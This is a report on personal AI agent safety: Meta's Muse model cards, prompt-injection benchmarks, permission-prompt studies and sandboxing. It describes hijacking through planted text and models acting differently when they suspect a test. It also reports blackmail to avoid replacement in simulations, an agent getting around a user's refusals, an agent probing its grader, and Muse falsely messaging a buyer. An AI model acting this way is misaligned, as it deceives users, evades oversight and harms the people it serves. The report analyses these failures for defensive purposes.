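Even a completed field can be nearly useless. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build agents, disclosed that a security firm had tried to break into it, but not the firm's methods or findings, so readers cannot judge how secure it is. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for its browser agent, Comet. Outside researchers had found several injection weaknesses in Comet during 2025.

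The 2025 edition used narrower criteria than the first, from 2024, so the two don't form a reliable trend. The 2025 cut-off came before OpenClaw became famous and before Muse and Dots existed.

### Meta's results on prompt injection

Meta followed the April report with a second in July, when it released version 1.1 of the model and opened it to outside developers. Roughly a third of each report covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, which Meta's safety framework requires it to assess before release. The pages on prompt injection matter more to someone deciding whether to connect an email account, and they make up about seven of the more than 150 pages in the April report.

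Several of Meta's figures come from a public test called AgentDojo. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the test's basic unit as a hijacking scenario. An agent is given an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, travel service, chat system or bank, and encounters data containing an attack while doing it. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. Meta made the test harder by replacing the fixed attacks with a second model that adapts its attacks to the agent's behaviour.

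The table combines figures from April with those in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Each percentage is the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded within the stated number of attempts. The table also includes Anthropic's Claude Opus because it was usually the hardest model to hijack.

| Test | Attempts | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July | Claude Opus 4.6, April | Claude Opus 4.8, July |
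|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (simulated office, travel and banking) | 1 | 11.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | 5 | 33.2% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Search-PI Complex (web research) | 1 | 77.3% | no result | 4.0% | no result |
| Search-PI Complex | 5 | 90.0% | no result | 6.7% | no result |
| SWE-PI Agent (programming) | 1 | no result | 24.2% | no result | 1.5% |
| SWE-PI Agent | 5 | no result | 68.2% | no result | 8.3% |
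| ART (private test by Gray Swan) | 1 | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| ART | 100 | 66.6% | 23.8% | 21.7% | 9.6% |

Muse Spark improved greatly in three months. On AgentDojo, version 1.1 was about as hard to hijack as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was somewhat easier. On the programming test, Muse Spark 1.1 was harder to hijack than GPT-5.5 (51.5% at the first attempt) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (91.9%), but much easier than Claude.

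Meta and Gray Swan, a security startup, produced all these figures, including those for competitors. They tested rival models through programming interfaces, without any extra safeguards those companies build into their apps. Gray Swan also ran GPT-5.5 on a lower reasoning setting than Meta used elsewhere, which may have made it look weaker. The table therefore compares models and can't establish which company sells the safest agent.

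The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of model. In Gray Swan's test of Muse Spark 1.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts was 23.8%. That is close to the 26% expected if every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). The 100-attempt rate matters when an attacker can send a hundred emails, so a card that gives only the single-attempt rate is of limited use.

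Neither report gives a prompt injection rate measured with the product's safeguards on. In April, Meta called its agent results "a forward-looking baseline, not an assessment of today's system", arguing that Meta AI did not yet have the broad access to users' other accounts that the attacks assumed. In July, Meta wrote that this assumption did apply.

Meta also conceded that the model's own resistance was "insufficient alone in agentic settings", and advised developers to add strict lists of permitted tools, a closed-off workspace and filters on outgoing data. Meta seems to have followed its own advice, since Muse's virtual machine and its Sentinel are controls of this sort, but it has not published a figure for how much they reduce successful attacks.

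### Overreach and memory

Meta also tested for harm that agents can cause without an attacker, unlike in prompt injection. For the July report it built SAVE-Bench, in which an agent works in a computer workspace where it either faces a hidden hazard or receives a vague or reckless instruction. The cases include destructive actions, privacy violations and unauthorised transactions. To score well, the agent must avoid doing harm and tell the user about the risk.

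Muse Spark 1.1 scored 90.7% when given a single instruction, the best result of the four models tested. It flagged the hazard in 90% of runs, and it almost always held back once it had recognised one. The weaker models failed mostly because they did not notice the hazard. They would probably benefit more from getting better at spotting hazards than from more warnings to be careful.

In longer conversations, where a simulated user could answer questions, Muse Spark 1.1 still came first but scored only 35.3%. This version of the test had just 23 tasks and was under development, so the exact score means little. The drop is still worrying, because personal agents work through long conversations and Yue's agent failed in a long session. The hazards in SAVE-Bench also come from programming workspaces, and a model that recognises a dangerous command may not recognise danger in an everyday task,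 such as responding to a dinner invitation.

The most relevant result for a personal agent may be Muse Spark's score on CIMemories, which Meta reported only in April. The test measures whether a model given personal details about a user discloses them where they don't belong. Muse Spark scored 78.3% on a deliberately pessimistic measure, meaning most of the details ended up in at least one inappropriate place. Claude Opus 4.6 was similar at 82.9%, but GPT-5.4 scored 5.1%, so the failure isn't inevitable. Meta noted that this use was not yet applicable to Meta AI.

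This privacy concern applies to Muse, which remembers the diets of a user's friends and sends out invitations. The July report has no section on it. Version 1.1 or a later version may be much better, as happened with prompt injection, but nobody outside Meta can tell from the published results.

### Which document covers Muse?

Muse launched on 8 September. Meta said it was powered by Muse Spark, its "most capable model to date", but didn't give a version number. It was almost certainly version 1.3, which had come out six days earlier, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Cards go out of date quickly at this pace of release. IntuitionLabs' *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (2026) lists release dates of 8 April for the original, 9 July for 1.1, 5 August for 1.2 and 2 September for 1.3, so the July report was two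 versions old when Muse launched.

Meta published an evaluation document for Muse Spark 1.3. Two articles describe its contents, one by the consultancy IntuitionLabs and the other, *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), by the web agency Tenten. The tests they list measure capabilities such as programming, operating a computer, office work and finding details in very long texts. Neither article mentions a result on prompt injection or overreach.

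Tenten also noticed that Meta had obtained its scores with the model's highest reasoning setting, which Meta was withholding from customers until it finished additional safety testing. That delay is sensible, but announcing future tests is again only a process assurance, and customers would learn more from the results.

For the product as a whole, the launch statement directs readers to two posts about how Meta designed Muse and built safety into it. The posts describe the parts, but Meta seems not to have published how often the complete agent failed in tests with its Sentinel, memory and payment tools running. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports that attacks occasionally got past the guardrails in tests before the launch, but "occasionally" could mean one attack in ten or one in 10,000.

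This matters more because Meta promised in April to provide additional reports if it deployed the model in "substantially different contexts" or released versions with different risks. It kept the promise at least twice. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* used a subset of the original tests to assess a variant that coordinates several agents and reasons for longer, and the July report covered access for outside developers. Using the model in an agent that reads a person's mail and spends their money is surely a different context from using it in a chatbot, so under the April wording the agent should have had a report too.

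Meta could reply that the promise was part of an assessment of catastrophic risks, and that booking restaurants adds little to those risks. That is a fair reading of the framework, but the April report also covered everyday failures. Meta could also argue that a detailed card would help attackers, which is a good reason to leave out how an attack works. But it has already published success rates for attacks on the model without its protections, so this is a weak reason to leave such rates out of the card.

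A useful card for Muse could be short. It would give the rate of successful injections with the Sentinel on and off, for one attempt and for a hundred, and the share of legitimate actions that the Sentinel blocks. It would also report how often Muse exceeds its task or discloses something from memory, and list the version and date. Meta already has tests for most of this.

### Who chooses the tests

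A developer chooses which tests go into its card and can change them between versions. The July report leaves out Search-PI, the web research test on which Muse Spark had done worst, with 77.3% of hard attacks succeeding at the first attempt. Meta replaced it with a test for programming agents, plausibly because it was opening the model to software developers and called programming a primary use. But personal agents routinely read web pages, and the change left Muse's users without an updated figure for the attack that concerns them most.

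Meta also changed which cases it used from AgentHarm, a test of whether an agent will carry out openly malicious requests. In April, Muse Spark scored 26.0%, where lower is better. In July, version 1.1 scored 3.4% on a filtered set of 108 cases, from which Meta had removed requests that did not break its rules. The filtering may well have improved the test, but the two scores can't be compared, and Meta did not report the older model's score on the filtered set.

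All of this can happen in good faith, because a team has to choose which tests to include and tests become less informative over time. A reader comparing two cards should therefore check which tests have disappeared before checking which scores have improved.

No evaluation is exhaustive, which Meta gives as its reason for also monitoring live traffic. Its April results for Meta AI describe only the weeks around launch, because the company frequently updates the underlying software.

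### Models that recognise a test

AI models can behave more carefully when they recognise that they are being tested. Before the April report, Meta had an outside organisation, Apollo Research, examine Muse Spark. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Muse Spark's written reasoning often identified a scenario as an alignment test, sometimes named Apollo, and gave the test as a reason to behave well.

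Meta then searched the model's reasoning for such remarks across its own tests. On public tests, Muse Spark's reasoning described the task as a possible evaluation in 17.6% of cases, compared with 1.0% on internal tests that Meta had never discussed publicly. (The report's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%, a similar gap.) The model's training data may have included information about the public tests, or Meta's internal scenarios may have been more realistic.

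A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem for a card only if it changes the results. Meta compared Muse Spark's results when it suspected a test with those when it did not, and found a statistically significant difference in three of 20 evaluations. One of the three tests whether a model declines to answer questions that have no good answer. Muse Spark correctly declined 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% when it did not. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the higher rate, because the questions that look most like a test may also be the easiest.

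The July report describes a test called Agentic Misalignment, which puts the model in charge of a simulated company's email and gives it a motive to do harm, for example by using blackmail to avoid being replaced. The original Muse Spark took the harmful action in 47.7% of runs, and version 1.1 did so in 1.1%. But in 75% of runs, version 1.1 voiced suspicion that it was being tested. It caused harm in 0.3% of those runs, compared with 4.1% of the rest.

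The headline figure of 1.1% is therefore probably too low, since real users' inboxes won't look like a famous experiment. But 4.1% is still far below 47.7%, so most of the improvement seems real. The main doubt is that Meta could count suspicion only when it appeared in the model's written reasoning. A model might act on a suspicion without writing it down, so some of the runs counted as unsuspecting may have been misclassified.

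Agentic Misalignment was the extreme case. Across the four tests that Meta checked this way in July, version 1.1 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 27.9% of samples on average. On a test of flattery, it did so in under 1%. If a model suspected a test nearly every time, researchers would have hardly any unsuspecting runs for comparison and would learn very little from Meta's method of separating the two groups.

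Better tests can make agents less likely to notice that they are being tested. When Meta first ran SAVE-Bench, agents noticed in about 30% of cases because a bug had left a strange command in the instructions. Some agents investigated the command and even tried to work out how Meta would grade them. After Meta fixed the bug, Muse Spark 1.1 voiced suspicion in six of 321 runs. For a personal agent, the most convincing test would use a realistic inbox containing years of routine mail, and a developer with millions of users should know what such an inbox looks like.

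### Checks from outside

Some outsiders publish results that the developer doesn't control. For example, Scale AI runs FORTRESS, a test of resistance to harmful requests, on a private set of prompts and posts the scores of competing models on a public leaderboard. In the results that Meta reproduced in July, Muse Spark 1.1 had a risk score of 12.3, compared with 16.3 for GPT-5.5, 18.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

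The original Muse Spark had scored about 20, so two versions released three months apart differed by almost eight points. That is a good reason to distrust any card that doesn't name the exact version. Private prompts also make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. But FORTRESS measures whether a model resists harmful requests from its own user, not whether it obeys instructions in a stranger's email, so a low score would not show that an agent is safe with a bank account.

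Outside checks can also confirm what a developer reports. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the original Muse Spark model handled well-defined steps of a cyberattack but did not complete a full attack in a set of scenarios called CyScenarioBench. Meta's April report gives a score of 0.0 on the same test. This agreement makes Meta's figure more credible, at least for that one ability.

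The best argument for cards, despite their gaps, is that a company that publishes a number, a method and a version gives other people something to dispute. Because Meta had described how it obtained one of its programming scores, Tenten could point out that the score was missing from the test's public leaderboard. Apollo's finding is public because Meta included it in its own report, along with results that placed Muse Spark last of four models on Gray Swan's test. When disclosure is purely voluntary, the least open developers have an advantage, because a company that publishes nothing never has to explain why a figure got worse.

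Even a process assurance is more useful when it includes details. For the April report, an outside team spent about 149 hours trying to get Meta AI to produce forbidden content. It made 58 attempts, nine of which succeeded. After Meta changed the system, the team retried 34 approaches that had worked against earlier versions, and two still succeeded. A reader can tell from these figures that the testers found faults and that Meta's changes fixed most but not all of them. The team tested a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's actions, but Meta could report the same kind of detail about an attack exercise on Muse.

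Few of Muse's users will read a 150-page report, and they shouldn't have to. Cards protect them indirectly, when a researcher or journalist notices that a test no longer appears, or that a promised report was never published, and asks the company why.

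## Permission prompts and the person who answers them

A permission prompt lets the person who knows what the task was for decide on the action an agent is about to take, whereas model cards describe how the agent behaved in past tests. Such prompts are an obvious safeguard for a personal agent, and most products use them in some form. How well they work depends on how people respond to them, which several studies examined in 2026.

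### Three forms of approval

Suppose an agent is planning a weekend trip and is about to book a hotel for $240. If the user must approve each action, the software stops before every tool call and shows a prompt with buttons to allow or deny the action. The user has to answer a prompt for the hotel booking, and also for searching the inbox for train times and adding the dates to a calendar.

With automated review, a program (usually another model) checks each action first. It allows actions that seem to fit the task and refers the rest to the user. The calendar entry would probably go through without a prompt, so the user might see one only for the hotel.

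Standing permissions let users decide in advance. A user sets a rule, such as "book hotels under $250 without asking", and the software applies it to later actions. A "never" rule blocks a type of action. Some systems also offer "ask", which leaves the decision for later by prompting the user for every action it covers.

Products combine these forms. In Muse, the Sentinel reviews each action, but users can also give standing permissions. Axios reports that users can limit these permissions to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

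Each form of permission has a known weakness. Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that commercial products often make people choose between tiring manual approvals and automated decisions that are hard to inspect or control, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). They also found, according to Yan, that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

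### Seeing what an approval will do

An approval gives the user real control only if the user sees what the action will lead to, understands it and has time to consider it. A refusal must also stop the agent from reaching the same result by another route. If any of these conditions is missing, the user may click "allow" without having decided very much.

The first two conditions were a problem for phones and browsers long before personal agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier research. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar ones. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to, or understood, the list of permissions that Android showed before installing an app. In 2013,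 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that the effect of a browser security warning depends strongly on its design. People don't ignore every warning, so it may be worth designing better ones.

Agents make permission prompts harder to judge because the reason to refuse may not appear in the requested action. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name, but approving it would send the data the user had ruled out sharing.

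The researchers tested whether a better prompt helps by having 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
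| All of this, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last version contained no information beyond the log, but it combined the relevant steps into a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Its adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger came from a chain of several steps, participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two versions.

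Even with the best prompt, people approved about one unsafe request in four, and they took twice as long as with the conventional prompt. Real users would probably do worse, because they may see hundreds of harmless requests before an unsafe one, whereas half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe.

Real accidents involve uninformative prompts too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including some about flaws that had not yet done any damage. In 31 of the 290, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

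Of the reports, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users switch on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. Altogether, problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents. People post about accidents but rarely about sessions without problems, so these reports help explain how approval fails but can't establish how often.

### Approval fatigue

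Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop looking at prompts after answering too many of them. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported.

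In the interviews, practitioners explained why. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

About 77% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This suggests that people can still pay some attention when a request looks serious.

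The participants were professionals, many of them recruited through the researchers' contacts and online groups, and they were mostly talking about programming agents. Of these, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, access that many of Muse's users have granted. If people this wary about privacy skim their permission prompts, Muse's users probably do too.

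Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent. This high rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. Suppose two requests in every 100 are bad. A careful user who refuses both of them and five harmless ones approves 93%, and so does a careless user who refuses seven harmless ones and approves both bad ones. Safety depends on how often people approve the bad requests, and the overall rate is very weak evidence of that.

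The 93% approval rate does help explain fatigue. Someone who has approved about 13 prompts for every one they refused has good reason to expect to approve the next one too.

### When the user says no

Refusals can fail too. One of the practitioners was fixing a program with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After the practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. It seemed to have found a way around the refusals, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new method complied with them.

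Salerno and colleagues point out that working around a denial is not necessarily a violation. If a user won't let an agent read a password file and the agent finds a way to do the job without any password, it has done well. Working around the denial is a problem when the user objected to the result and not only to the method. A person who refuses to let an agent email their phone number to a restaurant probably doesn't want the agent to type it into the restaurant's booking form either. Users can't make this distinction with an ordinary "deny" button, so the researchers recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

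An agent can get around a refusal by asking again. Suppose a user approves 40% of a certain kind of unwanted request. If the agent repeats a refused request and each answer is independent of the last, the chance of at least one approval rises to 64% after two attempts (1 − 0.6²) and 78% after three. Real users' answers aren't independent, because some people become firmer after the first refusal and others give in to be left alone.

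### What 113 people approved

Yan's August 2026 experiment is the most relevant to personal agents because it used everyday tasks. In it, 113 people from the US without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant sorted out the inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening.

Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading recent bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

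One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, where a model had decided in advance to let eight actions through and refer ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five of the necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, didn't fall into any category and ran automatically for this group.

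| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Users' own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they trailed approval of each action by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and automated review by 14.5 points. Only the first gap remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in every group allowed nearly all the necessary actions, so the better results did not come from refusing everything.

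Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), which left the decision until the agent tried to act. As a result, participants in this group were prompted about 199 of the 245 attempts at overreach, and they approved 133. Another 15 attempts ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked both attempts without any loss to the user. Participants couldn't know this when they set the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant later asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed.

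People also went against their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants which kinds of action an assistant should never take on its own. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt about such an action because their rule was "ask". They approved it in 24.

Yan can't explain why people who had set rules approved more than the others did. They may have assumed that the rules had already filtered out anything bad, but the experiment didn't test this. Ratings of control, effort and understanding did not differ reliably between the three groups, so a company can't learn from a satisfaction survey whether its prompts protect anyone.

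Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan counted an action as overreach when it went beyond the task, whether or not the participant welcomed it. Someone offered travel insurance for $12 may want it, and a call to the airport, which at least 84% of each group approved, does little harm. In such cases the prompt turns overreach into an offer that the user is free to accept. This defence is weaker for reading private messages, which between 35% and 74% of those asked allowed, or for publicly posting, where strangers can see it, that the user is away, which between 21% and 48% allowed.

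The study has other weaknesses. It has one author, the money and messages weren't real, and a session took about 11 minutes. Yan initially assigned people to groups at random, but then recruited more people only for the rules group because it had fallen behind in numbers. Among participants recruited before that change, the gap between setting rules and approving each action was similar, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had set rules. The four broad categories may also have led people to choose "ask", since "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride they needed.

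These weaknesses limit how far the exact percentages apply to Muse or Dots. The main result is harder to dismiss, because Yan planned and publicly registered the comparison of the three designs in advance, and the result contradicted the common-sense expectation that people's own rules would protect them better.

### How much gets past the gate

A gate can refer every bad action to the user and still let many of them through. Let r be the share of overreach that the gate refers to the user, and a the share of those referred actions that the user approves. A share of 1 − r goes ahead without the user seeing it. Of the share r that the user does see, a fraction a goes ahead as well. Together:

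share of overreach that passes = (1 − r) + r × a

In Yan's first two groups, the user saw every case of overreach, so r was 1 and the share that passed was equal to a. This share was 40.3% with approval of each action and 46.1% with automated review.

In the third group, "never" rules blocked some actions without prompting the user, so the formula must also subtract b, the share blocked this way. The share that passes is then (1 − r − b) + r × a. With r = 0.81, b = 0.13 and a = 0.67, that is about 60%, or 148 of the 245 attempts.

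To see what a company gains by improving each part, suppose an agent attempts 100 actions that go beyond its tasks. The gate refers 80 to the user and misses 20. The user approves 40 of the 80, so 60 actions go ahead in total, including the 20 the gate missed.

If the company improves the gate to refer 95 of the 100 actions, about 52 still go ahead (5 + 47.5). If it instead improves the prompt so that the user approves only a quarter of the 80, the total falls to 40 (20 + 20). With both improvements, it falls to about 29. Improving the gate stops more actions when users have better judgement. If users approve 90% of whatever they see, 90 of the 100 actions go ahead even when the gate refers them all.

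The same arithmetic applies to unwanted actions that an attacker causes, such as those Hossain and colleagues tested. If a gate referred all of them to the user, 55% would get through with the conventional prompt and 24% with the prompt arranged around the consequence.

The formula assumes that a refusal is final and that r is fixed. But a user can change r with one click by granting a standing permission for all future actions of some type. For that type, r drops to zero and every action goes ahead, including ones the user didn't foresee.

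### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, had Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that within a day, a buyer he didn't know had turned up outside his home late at night. Muse had agreed a price, given the buyer Robb's address and arranged the pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out.

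Robb found out afterwards from Muse. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Robb then told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any more pickups.

At first it was unclear whether Muse had gone beyond its permissions. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied to Robb that with similar reports, Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked permission correctly, but that he was still investigating this one.

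EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what Robb had permitted. Robb had given Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he learned that this standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls".

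On these facts, an earlier permission covered the messages, because Robb had supplied the address for pickups and allowed Muse to send replies without asking. Arranging a pickup is also a normal part of selling a keyboard, so it would be hard to call the whole episode overreach. But telling the buyer that Robb was home was an error regardless of the permission settings, because it was false.

The permission gave Robb no control over the visit. He had agreed to a type of message, and as a result a stranger came to his door at a particular hour. "Allow Always" for messages does not obviously mean "invite people to my home when I may be out", although Robb could have worked out that replies might lead to a visit, since he had given Muse a pickup address himself. According to Robb, Meta intends to make the prompt clearer, which suggests that the company also thinks users could misread it. Singleton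 could be right that no control had failed, and Robb could still have good reason to complain about what the control allowed.

The case partly resembles the invoice example, because each message was permissible and the trouble came from their combined effect. But Robb had not forbidden visits beforehand, so even a system that checked every step against his instructions might have found nothing wrong. The prompt needed to include a question about visits, for instance whether Muse could arrange for buyers to come to his address without checking with him first.

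Permissions often cover more than the task they were granted for. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user switched off a programming agent's deletion protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. Withdrawing a permission affects only future actions. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. That applies even more to an address that a buyer has already read.

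### Would asking less often be safer?

When Muse launched, Meta executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action could lead them to approve requests reflexively, which would undermine safety. Meta therefore designed Muse to request approval for more sensitive actions and to let lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them.

The reasoning is plausible, and the formula shows when it holds. Suppose that asking about everything wears people out so much that they approve 90% of the overreach they see, so 90% passes. A more selective gate might refer only 70% of the overreach, but to a user who is still paying attention and approves 40% of it. Then only 58% passes, made up of the 30% that the gate misses and the 28% that the user approves.

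If fatigue is milder and people who are asked about everything approve only 50% of the overreach, the selective gate is worse, because 58% passes under it. The gate would have to refer more than about 83% of the overreach to do better. The argument for fewer prompts therefore depends on how much attention they save and on how few bad actions the gate lets through without asking.

There is little evidence on how much attention fewer prompts would save. The practitioners' accounts suggest that fatigue is real, and Yan's experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. With automated review, participants answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. They still approved slightly more of the overreach (46.1% compared with 40.3%), though the difference could be due to chance. The extra seconds don't prove that they were more careful, because the review had removed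 many of the easy decisions. A session with 18 prompts is also too short to produce the fatigue of someone who has used an agent for months. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Meta's argument, but it also doesn't support the idea that people judge better as soon as they see fewer prompts.

It is also uncertain how many bad actions a gate would miss. The reviewing model in Yan's study referred all seven cases of overreach, but that was one short script. Yan mentions a separate test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

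Yan also built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that software can apply a user's rules to them. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. Sending its least certain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools it blocked or asked about from 4% to 7%. The test tools were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower.

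Robb's case shows a more basic problem, which is deciding what counts as sensitive. Meta gives emails and purchases as examples of sensitive actions. A Marketplace reply is neither, and most replies are harmless. Confirming that the keyboard is still available is trivial and giving out the seller's address is not, but both replies go through the same channel, so a permission check that sorts actions by tool will treat them alike. To tell them apart, the check would have to consider what the message contains and what the recipient will probably do next, which requires more judgement and therefore brings more errors.

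Narrower standing permissions would help. Robb could have let Muse answer questions and negotiate above a set price, while requiring it to ask before giving out his address or agreeing to a meeting. Few people will write such a rule before their first sale, because they don't yet know what they will need to restrict. Yan suggests that the system could propose narrower rules based on the user's past answers. After the user approves several messages to the same person, for instance, it might offer to stop asking about messages to that person but still ask about messages to strangers.

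Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approvals may come from habit or time pressure. A system that learns from them could therefore permanently allow an action that the user approved only because they were tired. Yan would have the user confirm each proposed rule. This offers some protection, but the confirmation is another prompt, and a tired user may approve it as readily as the others.

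Yan also proposes a way to avoid much of this problem for actions that people can undo. The agent could announce what it is about to do, wait for a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels, with the option to reverse the action later. Zhong and colleagues developed a similar system for files, which holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews the results and decides which to keep. Users then make fewer decisions, and they judge the results instead of guessing what a command will do.

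A countdown would suit actions that are easy to undo, such as adding a calendar entry or moving an email. It would have done little for Robb, who was out and may not have been looking at his phone. A home address is hard to take back once shared, so Muse would have had to wait for his answer, even at the risk of losing the buyer.

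## Limits enforced outside the model

Ordinary software and other companies' systems enforce some limits on an agent. These limits don't rely on permission prompts, which fail when people approve the wrong thing, or on training, which fails when a model makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instructions. Muse Spark has become harder to hijack since Meta's April report, but a company with millions of users still has to plan for the attacks that succeed.

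### How a limit can hold when the model is deceived

Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a hotel room for $240. An attacker has planted text in a page of reviews, and the model treats it as her instruction. From then on, the agent makes every tool call on the attacker's behalf. It tries to send her hotel password to a stranger, pay a fake booking site and break into other people's agents.

A model can't give a stranger a password it never received. In a well-designed system, the model receives only a label, such as "hotel login". When the agent needs to log in, a separate program finds the real password and enters it on the hotel's page. If the model sends the label to someone else, they can't use it to log in. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that credentials which never enter an agent's closed-off workspace can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or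 unexpected behavior by the model. The agent can still misuse the account after logging in, for instance by cancelling the user's other bookings.

The fake booking site gets a card number that works only once. The site can't charge the card again next month or sell the number, and the woman doesn't have to replace her real card. But the first payment may go through, unless the card also has a spending limit or works only at a named shop.

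The break-in fails if the agent runs in an isolated virtual machine, because the software that runs virtual machines stops programs in one from reaching the others. The agent can still wreck its own machine and the woman's files on it without affecting anyone else's.

A gate on outgoing requests can also block the message to the stranger. If the gate applies a fixed rule, such as allowing requests only to the hotel's website, the rule holds however the model behaves. But that rule would stop the agent from comparing hotels. A general-purpose agent therefore needs a gate that evaluates each request individually, which will sometimes produce errors.

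Each of these controls works only if every route to the outside passes through it and the agent cannot change it. Hiding a password from the model achieves nothing if the agent can open the file where the system stores it.

### Muse's Secure VM and Sentinel

Meta designed Muse along these lines. Sheasha explains that the company divides each user's virtual machine, which it calls a Secure VM, into two parts. The agent, the tools it runs and the user's files are in an inner part called the runtime cell. The security services run outside the cell, on the same virtual machine, because Meta expects the cell to process text from strangers.

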